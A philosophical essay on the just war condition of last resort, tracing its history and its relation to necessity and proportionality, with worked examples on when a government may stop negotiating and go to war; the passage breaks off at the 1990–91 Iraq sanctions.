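# Last resort in just war theory, and its relation to necessity and proportionality

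## What is the condition of last resort?

Just war theory concerns when war is morally permissible and how soldiers may fight it. Last resort is one of its conditions for going to war. Under this condition, war is permissible only if no adequate, less harmful way of achieving its just cause remains. For example, a government may not send an army to recover an occupied province if it could recover the province by negotiation, on decent terms and within a reasonable time.

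Much of the argument before the 2003 invasion of Iraq was about last resort. According to Begby, Reichberg and Syse's survey *The Ethics of War. Part II* (2012), many commentators at the time accepted that there was a just cause for war against Iraq but opposed the invasion because they thought negotiation and sanctions should have had longer to work.

### The conditions for going to war

Just war theorists judge a war twice. The principles of *jus ad bellum* (Latin for "right to war") concern the decision to resort to war, and those of *jus in bello* ("right in war") concern conduct once the fighting has begun. Seth Lazar, in the entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds the Latin names somewhat misleading and speaks of evaluating wars as a whole and evaluating individual acts within them. Last resort belongs to the first group. Most accounts, according to Begby and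 colleagues, put it beside five other conditions:

- Just cause: the government must be answering a wrong or threat of the right kind. Aggression is the standard case, and since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 most theorists have accepted mass killing inside another state as well.
- Legitimate authority: the decision must come from someone entitled to take it for the whole community. On the usual modern reading that means a state, which leaves the position of rebels unclear.
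- Right intention: the government must fight for its just cause and not use it as a pretext, for instance to push a competitor out of a trade in natural resources.
- Proportionality: the harm of the war must not be excessive in relation to the good it achieves or the harm it averts. Western powers arguably had a just cause to intervene when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, but they would have risked a nuclear war that killed millions.
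- Reasonable hope of success: a government may not spend lives on a futile war. If Norway's leaders had known in 1940 that they could not hold off Germany, they would have wronged their own soldiers by sending large numbers of them to die.
- Last resort: the government must not go to war while an adequate, less harmful way of achieving the just cause remains.

Fewer conditions govern conduct within war. Soldiers must discriminate, meaning they may not target non-combatants, and they must use proportionate means. Begby and colleagues split the second requirement in two: soldiers may use only as much force as their aim requires, and the aim must be important enough to justify that force. The idea behind last resort, that one should not do more harm than the aim requires, therefore also applies to a single bombing raid.

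Just war theorists commonly hold that a war must meet every condition to be just. On that view, a war that is not a last resort is unjust, however good its cause. The American ethicist James Childress, in *Just-War Theories* (1978), pointed out other ways to treat the conditions. Theorists could require only that a war more or less satisfy them, or rank them and consider some only after a war has met others. They could also treat each condition as a strong reason that a stronger one can outweigh.

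### Necessity, proportionality and liability in a single fight

Philosophers usually explain the central terms with examples of two people instead of two armies. Suppose a man attacks a woman with a knife, meaning to kill her. She has a gun, and a shot that breaks his leg would stop him as surely as one that kills him. She must break his leg. *Should You Stand Your Ground*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, reaches the same verdict for a broken arm. It discusses the American "stand your ground" laws, which drop this limit on self-defence.

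Under the necessity condition, one may do harm only if no less harmful option would work well enough. It is unclear what counts as "well enough" when the less harmful option is also less reliable. For example, if a woman could shoot her attacker in a way that is less harmful but also less likely to stop him, how much extra risk does she have to accept for his sake?

Proportionality appears to be a separate condition, requiring that the harm done not be excessive in relation to the good it achieves or the harm it averts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a case in which Angela is about to slap Victoria, who can prevent the slap only by killing Angela. The killing meets the necessity condition because nothing gentler would work, but it is plainly wrong. Killing the knife attacker, by contrast, would be proportionate, since he threatens a life, but unnecessary,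 because the shot to the leg would be enough to stop him.

Philosophers generally agree on four conditions of justified self-defence, according to Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). The defender must face an unjustified threat, there must be some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the attacker's, the force must be proportionate, and it must be necessary.

The usual reason for preferring the defender is that the attacker is liable, meaning that through his own conduct he has lost some of his protection against harm in defence of others. Philosophers contrast him with the workman in the trolley case, where an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. Only a much greater good can override that right, and many think that he or his family would have a claim to compensation.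 The knife attacker has no such claim. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence explains, a person is liable only to a certain amount of harm, and anything beyond that amount needs a different justification or is wrong.

One cannot simply add up injuries to find the least harmful option. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a victim ought to break the arm of the person threatening him rather than break an innocent bystander's finger. The options should be compared by morally weighted harm, which counts harm more or less heavily according to who suffers it.

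Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as 100 units of harm, a broken leg as 10 and a broken finger as 2, and that harm to the liable attacker counts at a tenth of its size. Suppose also that the woman has a third option, slamming a gate that would stop the attacker but break a passer-by's finger. Without this weighting, the gate does the least harm. With it, shooting the attacker in the leg counts as 1, using the gate as 2 and killing him as 10. She should therefore shoot him in the leg. If she cannot, she should use the gate rather than kill him, because his liability weakens his claim not to be harmed but does not remove it.

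Harm to people who are liable counts at a reduced rate, but philosophers disagree about who is liable, even in simple cases. Suppose that a careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control through no fault of her own and will kill a pedestrian. McMahan thinks she is liable because she chose a risky activity. Others hold that only people who are to blame for a threat are liable, so she is not. The disagreement is greater about war. Michael Walzer, the American political theorist whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is still the main reference point, held that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill. McMahan replied that only those who fight for an unjust cause have made themselves liable. If he is right, a comparison of a war with its alternatives should give close to full weight to the deaths of soldiers defending their country against aggression, and less weight to the deaths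 of the aggressor's soldiers.

### Where the condition comes from

The oldest text that theorists commonly cite on last resort is Cicero's *De Officiis* ("On Duties", 44 BC). Cicero wrote that disputes can be settled by discussion or by physical force. He held that discussion belongs to human beings and force to brutes, so states may turn to force only when they cannot use discussion. He also drew on the fetial code, the religious law under which Rome opened its wars, for the rule that no war is just unless it follows either an official demand for satisfaction or a warning and a formal declaration.

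The first passage concerns whether the matter can be settled another way. The second prescribes a procedure, which a government could follow fully while hoping that the enemy would refuse. Cicero was also less opposed to war than the first passage suggests, since he accepted wars for supremacy and glory if they had the same righteous grounds.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, did not list last resort among the conditions of a just war. In *War*, one of the questions of his *Summa Theologiae*, he required three things: the authority of a ruler, a just cause and an upright intention. Some of his reasoning comes close to last resort, though. He argued that a private person may not start a war because he can pursue his claim before the tribunal of a superior, which suggests that rulers may fight partly because they have no such court. He also borrowed Augustine's definition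 of just wars as wars that avenge injuries, waged against a people that has "neglected to make amends" or refused to restore what it took. This implies that the people had some chance to put things right. Aquinas did appeal to necessity when he let the faithful fight on feast days only for as long as necessity demanded it, but he did not apply it to the decision to go to war.

Early modern writers said more about peaceful settlement. Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit who died in 1617, held that before fighting, a prince must put his grievance to the other side and accept adequate reparation if they offer it. In *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius named three ways to settle a dispute without fighting, namely a conference between the parties, arbitration and drawing lots. They appear in a chapter on doubtful causes, so part of his concern was that rulers should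 not risk lives when they cannot be sure they are in the right. The modern condition is broader because it also binds rulers whose cause is beyond doubt.

The standard list of just war conditions was compiled recently, and last resort became a fixed part of it largely in the twentieth century. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, affirmed that governments have a right of self-defence once peaceful efforts have failed. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a letter on war and nuclear weapons, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops in the United States gave last resort its own heading and wrote that "all peaceful alternatives must have been exhausted". The bishops admitted "formidable problems" with this, because no international body had enough authority to mediate effectively in most conflicts, and outside powers that profited from a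 quarrel tended to obstruct its settlement.

The bishops quoted the council's sentence twice, in two different English versions. The first allows governments to defend themselves once "every means of peaceful settlement has been exhausted", and the second once "all peace efforts have failed". An effort can fail while other means remain untried, so a government that took the first version literally would have to wait longer than one that took the second.

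The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (1992), the official summary of Catholic doctrine, has a third formula. Paragraph 2309 sets four conditions for legitimate defence by military force. The damage that the aggressor inflicts must be "lasting, grave, and certain", other means of stopping it must have proved "impractical or ineffective", there must be serious prospects of success, and the use of arms must not produce graver evils than the one it removes. A government could show that a measure was impractical without trying it. For armed resistance to an oppressive ruler, paragraph 2243 uses the stricter word "exhausted" and adds a separate condition that no better solution can reasonably be foreseen. The difference may be deliberate, since rebels have no public authority behind them, or it may equally be an accident of drafting.

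The Holy See describes the four conditions of paragraph 2309 as the traditional elements of just war doctrine, which is generous given how little they overlap with Aquinas's three. The condition that the aggressor inflict grave damage corresponds loosely to his just cause, and a closing remark that those responsible for the common good must make the judgement recalls his requirement of authority. The conditions on other means, prospects of success and graver evils have no counterpart in Aquinas's list.

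Childress's 1978 article gives the clearest account of why last resort is a condition of just war. He started from the British philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which always count but can be overridden by a weightier duty. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a more urgent duty, for example, still owes the other person an explanation, and perhaps amends. Childress treated the duty not to injure or kill in the same way. A duty to protect the innocent can override it, but only if one cannot protect them by other means, because otherwise the two duties do not really conflict. He also found a version of last resort outside war, in Dietrich Bonhoeffer's thinking about the plot to kill Hitler, and similar tests in writing on civil disobedience and economic boycotts. Finally, he connected the condition with declarations of war. An ultimatum is a last attempt at persuasion, so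 the Roman formality that Cicero described has a moral purpose.

Not everyone accepted the addition. James Turner Johnson, a historian of the tradition who regarded many developments of the last three centuries as distortions, left last resort out of his reconstruction of *jus ad bellum* in the 1970s, partly because people tend to take it as condemning whoever uses force first. Childress denied that it implies this. Suzanne Uniacke has since written, in *The Condition of Last Resort*, that the condition is widely accepted as a basic element of the theory, and that it does not divide historical from contemporary theorists or traditionalists from revisionists. This is fair as a report on the general idea, but not every written list includes the condition, since Aquinas does not mention it and Johnson omitted it. Uniacke adds that the condition is defensible only under the right interpretation.

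### Necessity and proportionality in international law

International lawyers mainly use two of these terms, necessity and proportionality. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself against armed attack but does not expressly mention either condition. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that states must meet both conditions when they defend themselves. The court found this rule in customary international law, which arises from the settled practice of states. Force that meets both conditions must also comply with the law on conduct in war.

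An article in the journal *Justice* defending Israel's response to the Hamas attacks of October 2023 quotes the court's passage together with the Chatham House Principles, a statement of the law of self-defence by a group of international lawyers. Under these principles, peaceful means of ending or averting an attack must "have been exhausted or be unavailable", and there must be no practical non-military alternative that would be likely to work. The lawyers treated imminence as part of the same test, requiring the attack to be so close that there is no time to try peaceful measures with a reasonable chance of success. Necessity also limits the defender after fighting begins, because force must not exceed what is needed to avert or end the attack.

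Legal necessity therefore covers much of the ground that moralists assign to last resort. The match is imperfect, because the legal test belongs to self-defence, whereas last resort also governs a war to stop a massacre abroad. (The Charter has a related provision for the Security Council, which may turn to force when it considers that peaceful measures have failed or would fail.)

The legal sense of proportionality is also looser. Begby and colleagues quote one lawyer who ties it to the size, duration and target of the response, and concedes that it is not clear how far necessity and proportionality can operate separately. If proportionate force just means no more force than the defence requires, proportionality repeats necessity. Victoria's flamethrower is the least force that will prevent the slap, but she still may not use it, which is why moral philosophers want proportionality to mean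 something more.

### Three open questions

Read literally, the condition of last resort requires a government to have tried every peaceful option before it goes to war. Walzer objected that nobody could ever satisfy this strict version, because there is always something else to try. On Childress's milder reading, a government need not try measures that have no reasonable expectation of success. That reading leaves open who decides whether a measure is hopeless, and on what evidence.

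Another dispute is whether last resort differs from necessity. The Oxford Handbook chapter *Last Resort and Proportionality* defines a last resort as the least evil means of resistance, which makes "last resort" an older name for necessity. Begby and colleagues, by contrast, discuss a reformulation that requires leaders to seriously consider all reasonable non-violent options. Leaders could meet that requirement conscientiously, miss an option that would have worked, and so fight an unnecessary war.

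Necessity may itself be a kind of proportionality. Thomas Hurka argues in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that the two conditions involve the same weighing of benefits against harms, done first for the war on its own and then for each alternative to it. Eamon Aloyo goes further in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, arguing that every account of last resort either recommends the wrong policy or repeats what proportionality already covers, so just war theorists could drop the condition without losing anything.

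## Is there always another resort?

Walzer has objected to the condition of last resort for years. In March 2003, writing in The New York Review of Books about the coming invasion of Iraq, he called lastness "a metaphysical condition" that nobody reaches in real life, because "it is always possible to do something else, or to do it again". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Just and Unjust War in the 21st Century* (2017), a public conversation with the council's president, Richard Haass, he said that a government can always send another diplomatic note or ask the United Nations for another vote. Haass compared this with the paradoxes of Zeno, who argued that a runner can never finish a race because he must always cover half the remaining distance first.

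Walzer objects that the peaceful options never run out, and that even if they did, nobody could know it.

Whether the options run out depends partly on how one counts them. Suppose a government wants to recover an occupied province and has sent the occupier nine diplomatic notes. If a tenth note in the same words counts as a new option, the options never run out, but only in a trivial sense. Yet one cannot simply exclude all repeats, because an occupier who rejected a mediator four times may accept him the fifth time if his army is short of fuel or his allies have grown tired of him.

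Jeangène Vilmer (2012), in *Quand intervenir*, an article on armed humanitarian intervention, gives several reasons for the claim about knowledge, none of which depends on counting resorts. Governments keep much of their diplomacy secret, so scholars and the public cannot tell whether they exhausted it, and the diplomats see only their own country's part. To act at the last possible moment, a government would also have to know what the killers will do next month. And after any intervention, critics can say that a few more weeks of talks or sanctions would have worked, which nobody can check. He adds that people tend to judge the timing of an intervention by its results, which ministers do not know when they decide. Observers thought that NATO had attacked too early over Kosovo, where the bombing killed many civilians, and that the intervention in East Timor, which went well, should have come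 sooner.

Either claim is enough to defeat strict last resort, because no war could ever meet it. Even a government defending against an invasion could send another diplomatic note while the tanks advance. Walzer told Haass that for a country under attack, fighting back is the first resort and entirely legitimate. *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* considers a government that tries to satisfy the strict version within a few hours by attempting diplomacy, then sanctions on key individuals, then comprehensive sanctions. Aloyo rejects this because most measures need time to work. It would also turn the condition into a formality.

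### What Walzer keeps

In the same 2003 essay, Walzer called lastness a necessary caution, telling governments to look hard for alternatives before they fight, even when they have a just cause. He also wrote that the best argument against the war was that alternatives remained even at that late hour. In *No Strikes*, published in The New Republic in 2002, he had written that he saw no sufficient reason for making war the first resort, whether or not it is properly the last.

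Walzer's views are in some tension. He explained elsewhere that he had always resisted the phrase "last resort" because lastness is often a mere excuse, and he cited French conduct in the months before the invasion. Yet he condemned the invasion on the ground that measures short of full-scale war would almost certainly have disarmed Iraq, which sounds very much like saying that the war was not a last resort.

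The two positions are consistent if we distinguish the claim that a government must try everything before fighting from the claim that it must not fight while an adequate and less harmful option remains. Walzer's objection defeats only the first claim. Sending a tenth identical diplomatic note is another option, but it is not an adequate way to recover a province. Tighter sanctions and continued inspections might have been an adequate way to disarm Iraq, and Walzer could say so without assuming that a government's options eventually run out.

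Walzer's critics complain that he is inconsistent about this. A 2005 post on the blog *just us*, prompted by Corey Robin's review of Walzer's essays in the London Review of Books, objects that he implies terrorists must have tried everything, more than once, before they can set non-violent methods aside, but treats "last" as merely a warning to be careful when it applies to armies. The post imagines trade unionists in El Salvador in the early 1980s, just after a death squad has murdered one of their organisers, and asks whether Walzer would advise them to go on doing the same thing.

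The complaint seems fair on the question of whether other options remain. If a government can always try something else, so can an insurgent, and neither can be required to exhaust every alternative. Walzer could still hold terrorists to a higher standard because they deliberately kill innocent people, but that is an objection to whom they kill, and it would apply however many strikes and petitions they had tried first.

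### Reasonable chances and reasonable time

Most just war theorists reply to Walzer with a reading like Childress's, which requires trying only the alternatives that have a reasonable chance of success. Aloyo examines four readings of last resort and argues that this one escapes Walzer's objection. He cites A. J. Coates, who holds that governments must exhaust the effective alternatives to war, and so must try sanctions only if sanctions would work. Aloyo's own example is Syria, where sanctions on Bashar al-Assad's government were unlikely to stop the killing in the short or medium term. Strict last resort would still have required other governments to impose them, losing time in which they might have saved lives by other means.

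There is no fixed chance of success above which a government must try an alternative before going to war. Suppose a government is about to start a war that will kill thousands, and a telephone call to the enemy's president has a 1 per cent chance of preventing it. The government should make the call, because it would lose nothing by doing so. Now suppose a year of negotiation has a 20 per cent chance of success, but the enemy will kill 50,000 people during that year, and a war would kill 5,000. The government should not wait, even though the negotiation is much more likely to succeed than the call.

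McMahan and the American philosopher Larry May avoid setting a percentage by comparing the peaceful option with the war. In the passages Aloyo quotes, they hold that war is wrong if a peaceful means would be equally effective. Taken strictly, this test is too permissive, because a government could ignore talks with an 85 per cent chance of recovering the province if war had a 90 per cent chance. Walzer's phrase, "similar or nearly similar effectiveness", is better, but it does not specify how much effectiveness a government should give up to spare a given number of lives.

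The other common reply is that each option needs only a reasonable time to work. This answers the worry that a government could always give sanctions another month, since at some point it may treat sanctions that have not worked as having failed. Time matters because delay kills people. Jeangène Vilmer asks whether others are dying while governments take time to exhaust their options. Delay can also make the eventual war worse. In one of Aloyo's examples, a ruler under sanctions guesses that an attack may follow and builds up his army, so a later war would do more harm. That war might even become impermissible because its chance of success has fallen too low. Coates makes a similar point with Churchill's remark that if Hitler's opponents had risked a "little war" earlier, they might have avoided the great one.

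But people who want to wait also appeal to the idea of a reasonable time. According to *The Gulf War and the Criterion of Last Resort* (2024), many critics of the 1991 war thought that sanctions against Iraq should have had more time, and that the American decision to double the forces in the Gulf had in effect pre-empted them. Both sides of such a dispute can agree that governments should allow a reasonable time, so to settle it they would have to say what harm another month would do and what it might achieve.

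### The hidden button

Neither reply addresses the claim that nobody can know when the options have run out, since a government can misjudge an option's chances. The usual answer is that last resort should be evidence-relative, meaning that we should judge a government by what it could reasonably believe on the available evidence. Lazar defends this approach for single fights in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*.

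In his main example, a man faces an attacker who means to kill him. He can shoot her dead or press a hidden button under his desk, which would raise an impenetrable barrier between them. He does not know that the button exists, and nobody could expect him to know. He shoots her. Killing her was unnecessary given all the facts, but on the evidence he had, it was the least harmful way to save his life.

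Lazar adds two cases in which luck makes the outcome differ from what the evidence suggested. In one, a defender shoots his attacker in the leg to avoid killing her, but the bullet cuts an artery and she bleeds to death. Had he shot her in the head, the bullet would have lodged harmlessly in her skull. In the other, the defender could shoot his attacker in the head without endangering a bystander, but he throws a grenade instead, and by a fluke both she and the bystander survive. If necessity depends on the facts, the leg shot fails the condition and the grenade meets it. Most people would surely judge the two men the opposite way, which is the result if necessity depends on the evidence.

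Lazar keeps the evidence in his definition of necessity because risk alone doesn't account for what the defender knows. Risk is enough to explain why a shot to the leg is generally preferable to a shot to the head. But pressing the button would have risked less harm than shooting, whether or not the defender knew about it.

He also points out that something like a hidden button nearly always exists. A defender who can shoot an attacker dead can almost always also disable her without killing her, by shooting her in just the right place at just the right angle. But the defender does not know which shot that is, so knowing that one exists does not help him.

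The same is probably true of wars. Some concession might satisfy the enemy's president, or some message might persuade his generals to desert him. If such options count even when no reasonable government could have found them, war is almost never necessary. If only options that the evidence supports count, the government has to judge reasonably that no remaining option is worth trying, but it does not have to know that it has exhausted every option.

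Lazar sets aside the question of what evidence counts as available. A government that has recalled its ambassador and never asked its intelligence service whether the enemy wants a way out will have little evidence of a peaceful alternative, through its own fault. If that kind of ignorance excused it, governments would have a reason not to enquire. So an evidence-relative test needs a duty to look for alternatives, which is close to what Walzer meant by a caution. Lango (2014), in *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, goes further and puts the burden of proof on those who propose to use force, who must show by clear and convincing evidence that their war meets the conditions.

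### Accepting the pacifist result

Lazar rejects the fact-based test because it would make lethal defence almost always impermissible, though sometimes excusable. He calls this "a very short route to pacifism", and says that those who find pacifism untenable for other reasons must choose the evidence-relative test. This argument assumes that pacifism is untenable, so it gives anyone who disagrees no reason to reject the fact-based test. Aloyo also wants to avoid pacifism, arguing that it would sometimes require non-violent options that leave more innocent people severely harmed than a war would. Some pacifists would reply that killing is wrong even when it prevents more deaths, and others that wars rarely turn out as well as their supporters expect.

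The fact-based test is also more plausible than Lazar's phrase suggests. If someone who knows about the button shouts to the defender just before he fires, the defender should obviously press it, and he would be grateful for the warning. He wanted to know whether he had to kill, and his evidence mattered only as a guide to that. If he learns about the button afterwards, he has a reason to be appalled that he would not have if there had never been one. A pacifist can say that this is because the killing was wrong, although nobody should blame the defender for it. This view need not be harsh on people who defend themselves against sudden attack, but it is harsher on governments, which plan their wars for months and can hardly rely on an excuse in advance.

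Still, the fact-based test is a poor guide to action, since nobody can follow it. The grenade case makes this especially awkward for a pacifist, because under the test the man who threw the grenade and was lucky acted permissibly. The test also does not support the full pacifist position that violence is never permissible, because it would permit killing in the rare case where no harmless option exists.

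Another part of Lazar's paper gives pacifists a better argument, one that does not depend on unknown facts. A person attacked in the street usually knows that the threat is real and unjustified, who is responsible, and that stopping the attacker will end it. Soldiers often cannot tell whether their enemy's cause is unjust or whether the particular people they kill are liable, and killing any one enemy soldier probably contributes little to victory. The greater these doubts, the harder it is to justify choosing a more harmful option for a somewhat better chance of success. Lazar allows that extreme doubts could require a defender to surrender, or to use non-violent means that will very probably fail.

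He concludes that if soldiers had to meet the standard of necessity that applies to a single fight, killing in war would be implausibly hard to justify, so war must have a more permissive standard. A pacifist can instead keep the standard and reject war. The choice depends on whether one is more confident that some wars are justified or that the same morality governs killing in and out of war. The pacifist's case is strongest for wars with unclear causes and conscript armies. It is weaker where the threat is plain, as when soldiers or militias are massacring villagers, because there is little doubt about who is liable or what will happen if nobody stops them.

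### When to stop talking

For those who accept that some wars are justified, a simple calculation shows how a government can reach a last resort even though it never runs out of options. Suppose that an enemy has seized a province and is killing its inhabitants. A war now would certainly free the province, at a cost of 20,000 lives. Each month of talks costs 1,000 lives, because the killing continues, and adds 500 to the toll of a later war, because the enemy digs in. The talks have some probability p of freeing the province by the end of the month. The government can fight now, or talk for one more month and fight if the talks fail:

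- Fighting now costs 20,000 lives.
- Talking for a month costs 1,000 lives, plus 20,500 more if the talks fail. The expected cost is 1,000 + (1 − p) × 20,500.

Talking leads to fewer expected deaths if 20,500 × p is greater than 1,500, which means p must exceed about 7.3 per cent. On average, talking saves 550 lives if p is 10 per cent and loses 475 more if p is 5 per cent.

Suppose now that the talks begin with a 20 per cent chance of success, and that the chance halves with every month of failure.

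| Month | Cost of fighting at the start of the month | Chance that the talks succeed this month | Chance needed to justify talking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20% | 7.3% | Talk |
| 2 | 20,500 | 10% | 7.1% | Talk |
| 3 | 21,000 | 5% | 7.0% | Fight |

War is the last resort at the start of the third month, even though the government could still hold a third round of talks, and a fourth. The government does not know that the third round would fail, but it has judged that the chance of success is too small to justify the harm that would be done during that month.

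There is a 72 per cent chance that both rounds of talks fail and the government has to fight. In that case 23,000 people die, 3,000 more than if it had fought at once. The plan was still right, though critics will say that the government should have fought immediately. Counting the cases in which the talks succeed, the plan's expected death toll at the outset was 16,920, against 20,000 for immediate war.

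The probability has to cover everything the government could do in the month. Ten measures with a 1 per cent chance each would all look hopeless if considered singly. But if they are independent and the government can try them all at once, together they have a chance of about 9.6 per cent, which is enough to justify the month. A government should therefore not dismiss weak options one by one.

The threshold of 7.3 per cent also assumes that the government will fight next month if the talks fail. If it instead keeps talking until the talks succeed, and the chance of success is p every month, the expected loss from talking is 1,000 divided by p, which is less than 20,000 whenever p is above 5 per cent. With a steady chance of 6 per cent, one more month of talks, then war if they fail, is worse than fighting now, but talking until they succeed is better than either. With a steady chance of 10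 per cent, the government should always allow another month, however many rounds have failed. In practice, repeated failure is evidence that the chance was never that high. Talks with a 10 per cent chance each month would fail twenty times in a row only about 12 per cent of the time.

The calculation wrongly treats all deaths alike. Suppose that 60 per cent of those who would die in the war are enemy soldiers who are liable, that their deaths count at a tenth of the usual weight, and that everyone who dies during the talks is an innocent inhabitant of the province. The war's toll is then equivalent to 9,200 deaths, a month's delay adds 230 to that, and the deaths during the month of talks count as 1,000. The threshold rises to about 13 per cent, so the government should stop talking sooner.

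It also matters who does the killing. The enemy kills the 1,000 people who die during a month of talks, whereas the government's own forces would kill many of those who die in the war. Many philosophers think it is worse to kill people than to fail to save them. If the government's forces would cause half of the war's deaths, and each of those counted double, the threshold would fall to about 5.7 per cent, and the government should talk for longer. The two adjustments move the threshold in opposite directions, and there is no agreed way to set either weight.

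The greatest difficulty is that nobody can measure p. One minister may put it at 3 per cent and another at 12, each for good reasons, and a minister who wants the war will be tempted by the lower figure. If the government trusts the two equally, it should use 7.5 per cent and talk for another month, but the expected saving is fewer than 40 lives, which is tiny compared with the error in either guess. Under Lango's burden of proof, the government need not average the two estimates. The second minister's doubt would probably be enough to require another month of talks, and if they failed, the delay would have caused 1,500 deaths.

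## Must the alternatives be tried, or only judged hopeless?

A government that wants to go to war can reject a peaceful alternative such as sanctions by showing that it tried them and they failed, or by arguing that they would never have worked. On the common view, as Aloyo describes it in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, the government may skip only options that never had a reasonable chance of success, and it must try the others and see them fail. The main legal and policy texts are more lenient, though they differ on how sure a government must be that an untried option would fail.

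### What the texts ask for

Article 42 of the UN Charter (*Chapter VII*) lets the Security Council use force if it considers that sanctions and other measures short of force "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council may therefore authorise a war without imposing sanctions first. It only has to "consider" them inadequate, and the article sets no standard of evidence. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains that the UN has no army, so the Council uses the article to authorise coalitions, regional organisations or peacekeepers to fight. Some of the governments that vote on whether sanctions would work may already have troops ready to fight.

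The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which Canada set up after the Kosovo war, was more careful in its 2001 report. The report introduced the "responsibility to protect", the idea that other states may have to step in when a government massacres its people or cannot prevent a massacre. The commission wanted governments to explore every non-military option, but it did not insist that each one "must literally have been tried and failed", because there is often no time. It required reasonable grounds for believing that an untried option would have failed.

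In its next paragraph the commission was stricter. Where a state is fighting an insurgent minority, outside powers may consider force only after good faith attempts at a compromise have failed because one or both sides would not give way. Somebody must have negotiated, and a forecast that talks would fail is not enough. The commission did not explain the difference. Perhaps it thought that talks can often settle a quarrel over autonomy, whereas a government bent on genocide has usually stopped bargaining.

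Lango starts from a test that a UN panel proposed in 2004, which resembles the commission's, and raises the standard of proof. A government must presume that a peaceful measure is worth attempting unless it has clear and convincing evidence otherwise, a standard that in American law lies between a balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. It must also describe the measure in enough detail for others to assess it, so simply asserting that diplomacy is pointless is not enough. Lango also lets a government reject a measure for reasons other than likely failure, if the measure would do more harm than good or would be "substantially more awful" than the military action.

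The standards can lead to different conclusions in the same case. Suppose a government puts the chance that sanctions will free an occupied province at 30 per cent. It probably has reasonable grounds to expect failure, and the Security Council could consider the sanctions inadequate. But a 30 per cent chance of success is not clear and convincing evidence that the sanctions will fail, so under Lango's rule the government must impose them unless waiting would be much worse than fighting.

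### What a refusal proves

If last resort is evidence-relative, trying an alternative matters because of what the government learns from it. Suppose that of every 100 governments in the enemy's position, 40 would settle on decent terms, and that ministers cannot tell which kind they face. They make a decent offer. Of the 40, 32 accept and 8 refuse because they suspect a trick. The other 60 also refuse. An enemy that refuses is therefore one of 68 governments, only 8 of which would settle, so the chance that it would settle has fallen from 40 per cent to about 12.

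Now suppose that the offer contains a demand no government would accept. All 100 refuse, so the chance that the enemy would settle on decent terms is still 40 per cent. The ministers can truthfully announce that the enemy rejected their offer, but they have learned nothing about whether peace was available. They have also used up time and may have taught the enemy not to take the next offer seriously.

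Even a genuine attempt at an alternative satisfies last resort only for a time. Lango first worded his principle to forbid war while any reasonable measure remained unattempted, then reworded it to forbid war while it is still reasonable to attempt one. Under the second wording, a government whose talks failed in the spring may have to talk again in the autumn if something has changed. He applies the same test throughout a war, and writes that negotiating while fighting is sometimes the best way to find out whether negotiation is hopeless. If at some critical point a government can no longer show that talks are hopeless or would have ruinous consequences, he argues, it must stop fighting, "even if we scent victory."

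### Marks of a genuine attempt

A genuine offer contains terms that the other side could accept, even if it dislikes them. An aggressor has no claim to keep part of what it took. "Leave the province and we will not attack you" is a harsh demand, but a government can meet it and survive. If the demand also includes control of the enemy's capital, a refusal does not show whether the enemy would have agreed to leave the province.

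The attempt also needs enough time. A government that sets a deadline should be able to explain why the measure, if it could work, would have worked by then. But more time does not always help. The IDRC report warns that general economic sanctions tend to develop holes and deteriorate, especially when poorly monitored, so a second year of sanctions may achieve less than the first.

This makes resources part of the test. Sanctions need monitors and ships, inspections need inspectors, and mediators need something to offer. The commission complained that the UN had no fund mediators could use to "sweeten the pot" at short notice. A government that spends billions moving an army to the border but leaves the talks to a few overworked diplomats has tried much harder to prepare for war than to avoid it.

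Finally, the government must be ready to give up the war if an alternative works. If it wants something else from the war, such as the fall of the enemy's regime, it will be tempted to add a new demand whenever the enemy meets an old one. Outsiders can test this by asking, before the deadline, exactly what would make the government call off the attack.

A threat of force can be part of a genuine attempt to avoid war. Lango counts such threats as non-military measures and concludes that a government must try every reasonable threat before it fights. But the enemy has a reason to give in only if it believes that giving in will prevent an attack. A government that will attack regardless of what the enemy does has not really made a threat.

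### When trying costs too much

Lango's main example of harmful delay is Darfur, in western Sudan. The government and the rebels signed a limited ceasefire in April 2004. A year later, possibly 10,000 or more people, most of them civilians, were dying every month, and talks had not resumed since December. Lango imagines a Security Council divided between members who want to intervene and members who want to keep negotiating. The first group concedes that it has no clear and convincing evidence that talks would fail, but argues that more months of talks would be substantially more awful than a limited intervention. Lango suggests that both groups might agree on a no-fly zone while the talks continue. He also imagines the two groups in July 2011, when the fighting was sporadic, and has them agree to negotiate first.

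So a war can be permissible even if nobody has shown that the alternative is hopeless. I find this hard to deny in a case like Darfur, where a month's delay cost thousands of lives.

But people who want a war nearly always claim that delay helps the enemy, and outsiders can check much of this claim. They can ask whether the enemy is killing people now, whether it is fortifying what it has seized, and whether trying an alternative could itself keep the situation from changing. For example, an interim agreement that stops an enemy's weapons programme during negotiations removes most of the disadvantage of negotiating.

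### Sanctions against Iraq, 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo, and on 29 November it authorised force if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January. The bombing began on 17 January 1991, a little over five months after the embargo.

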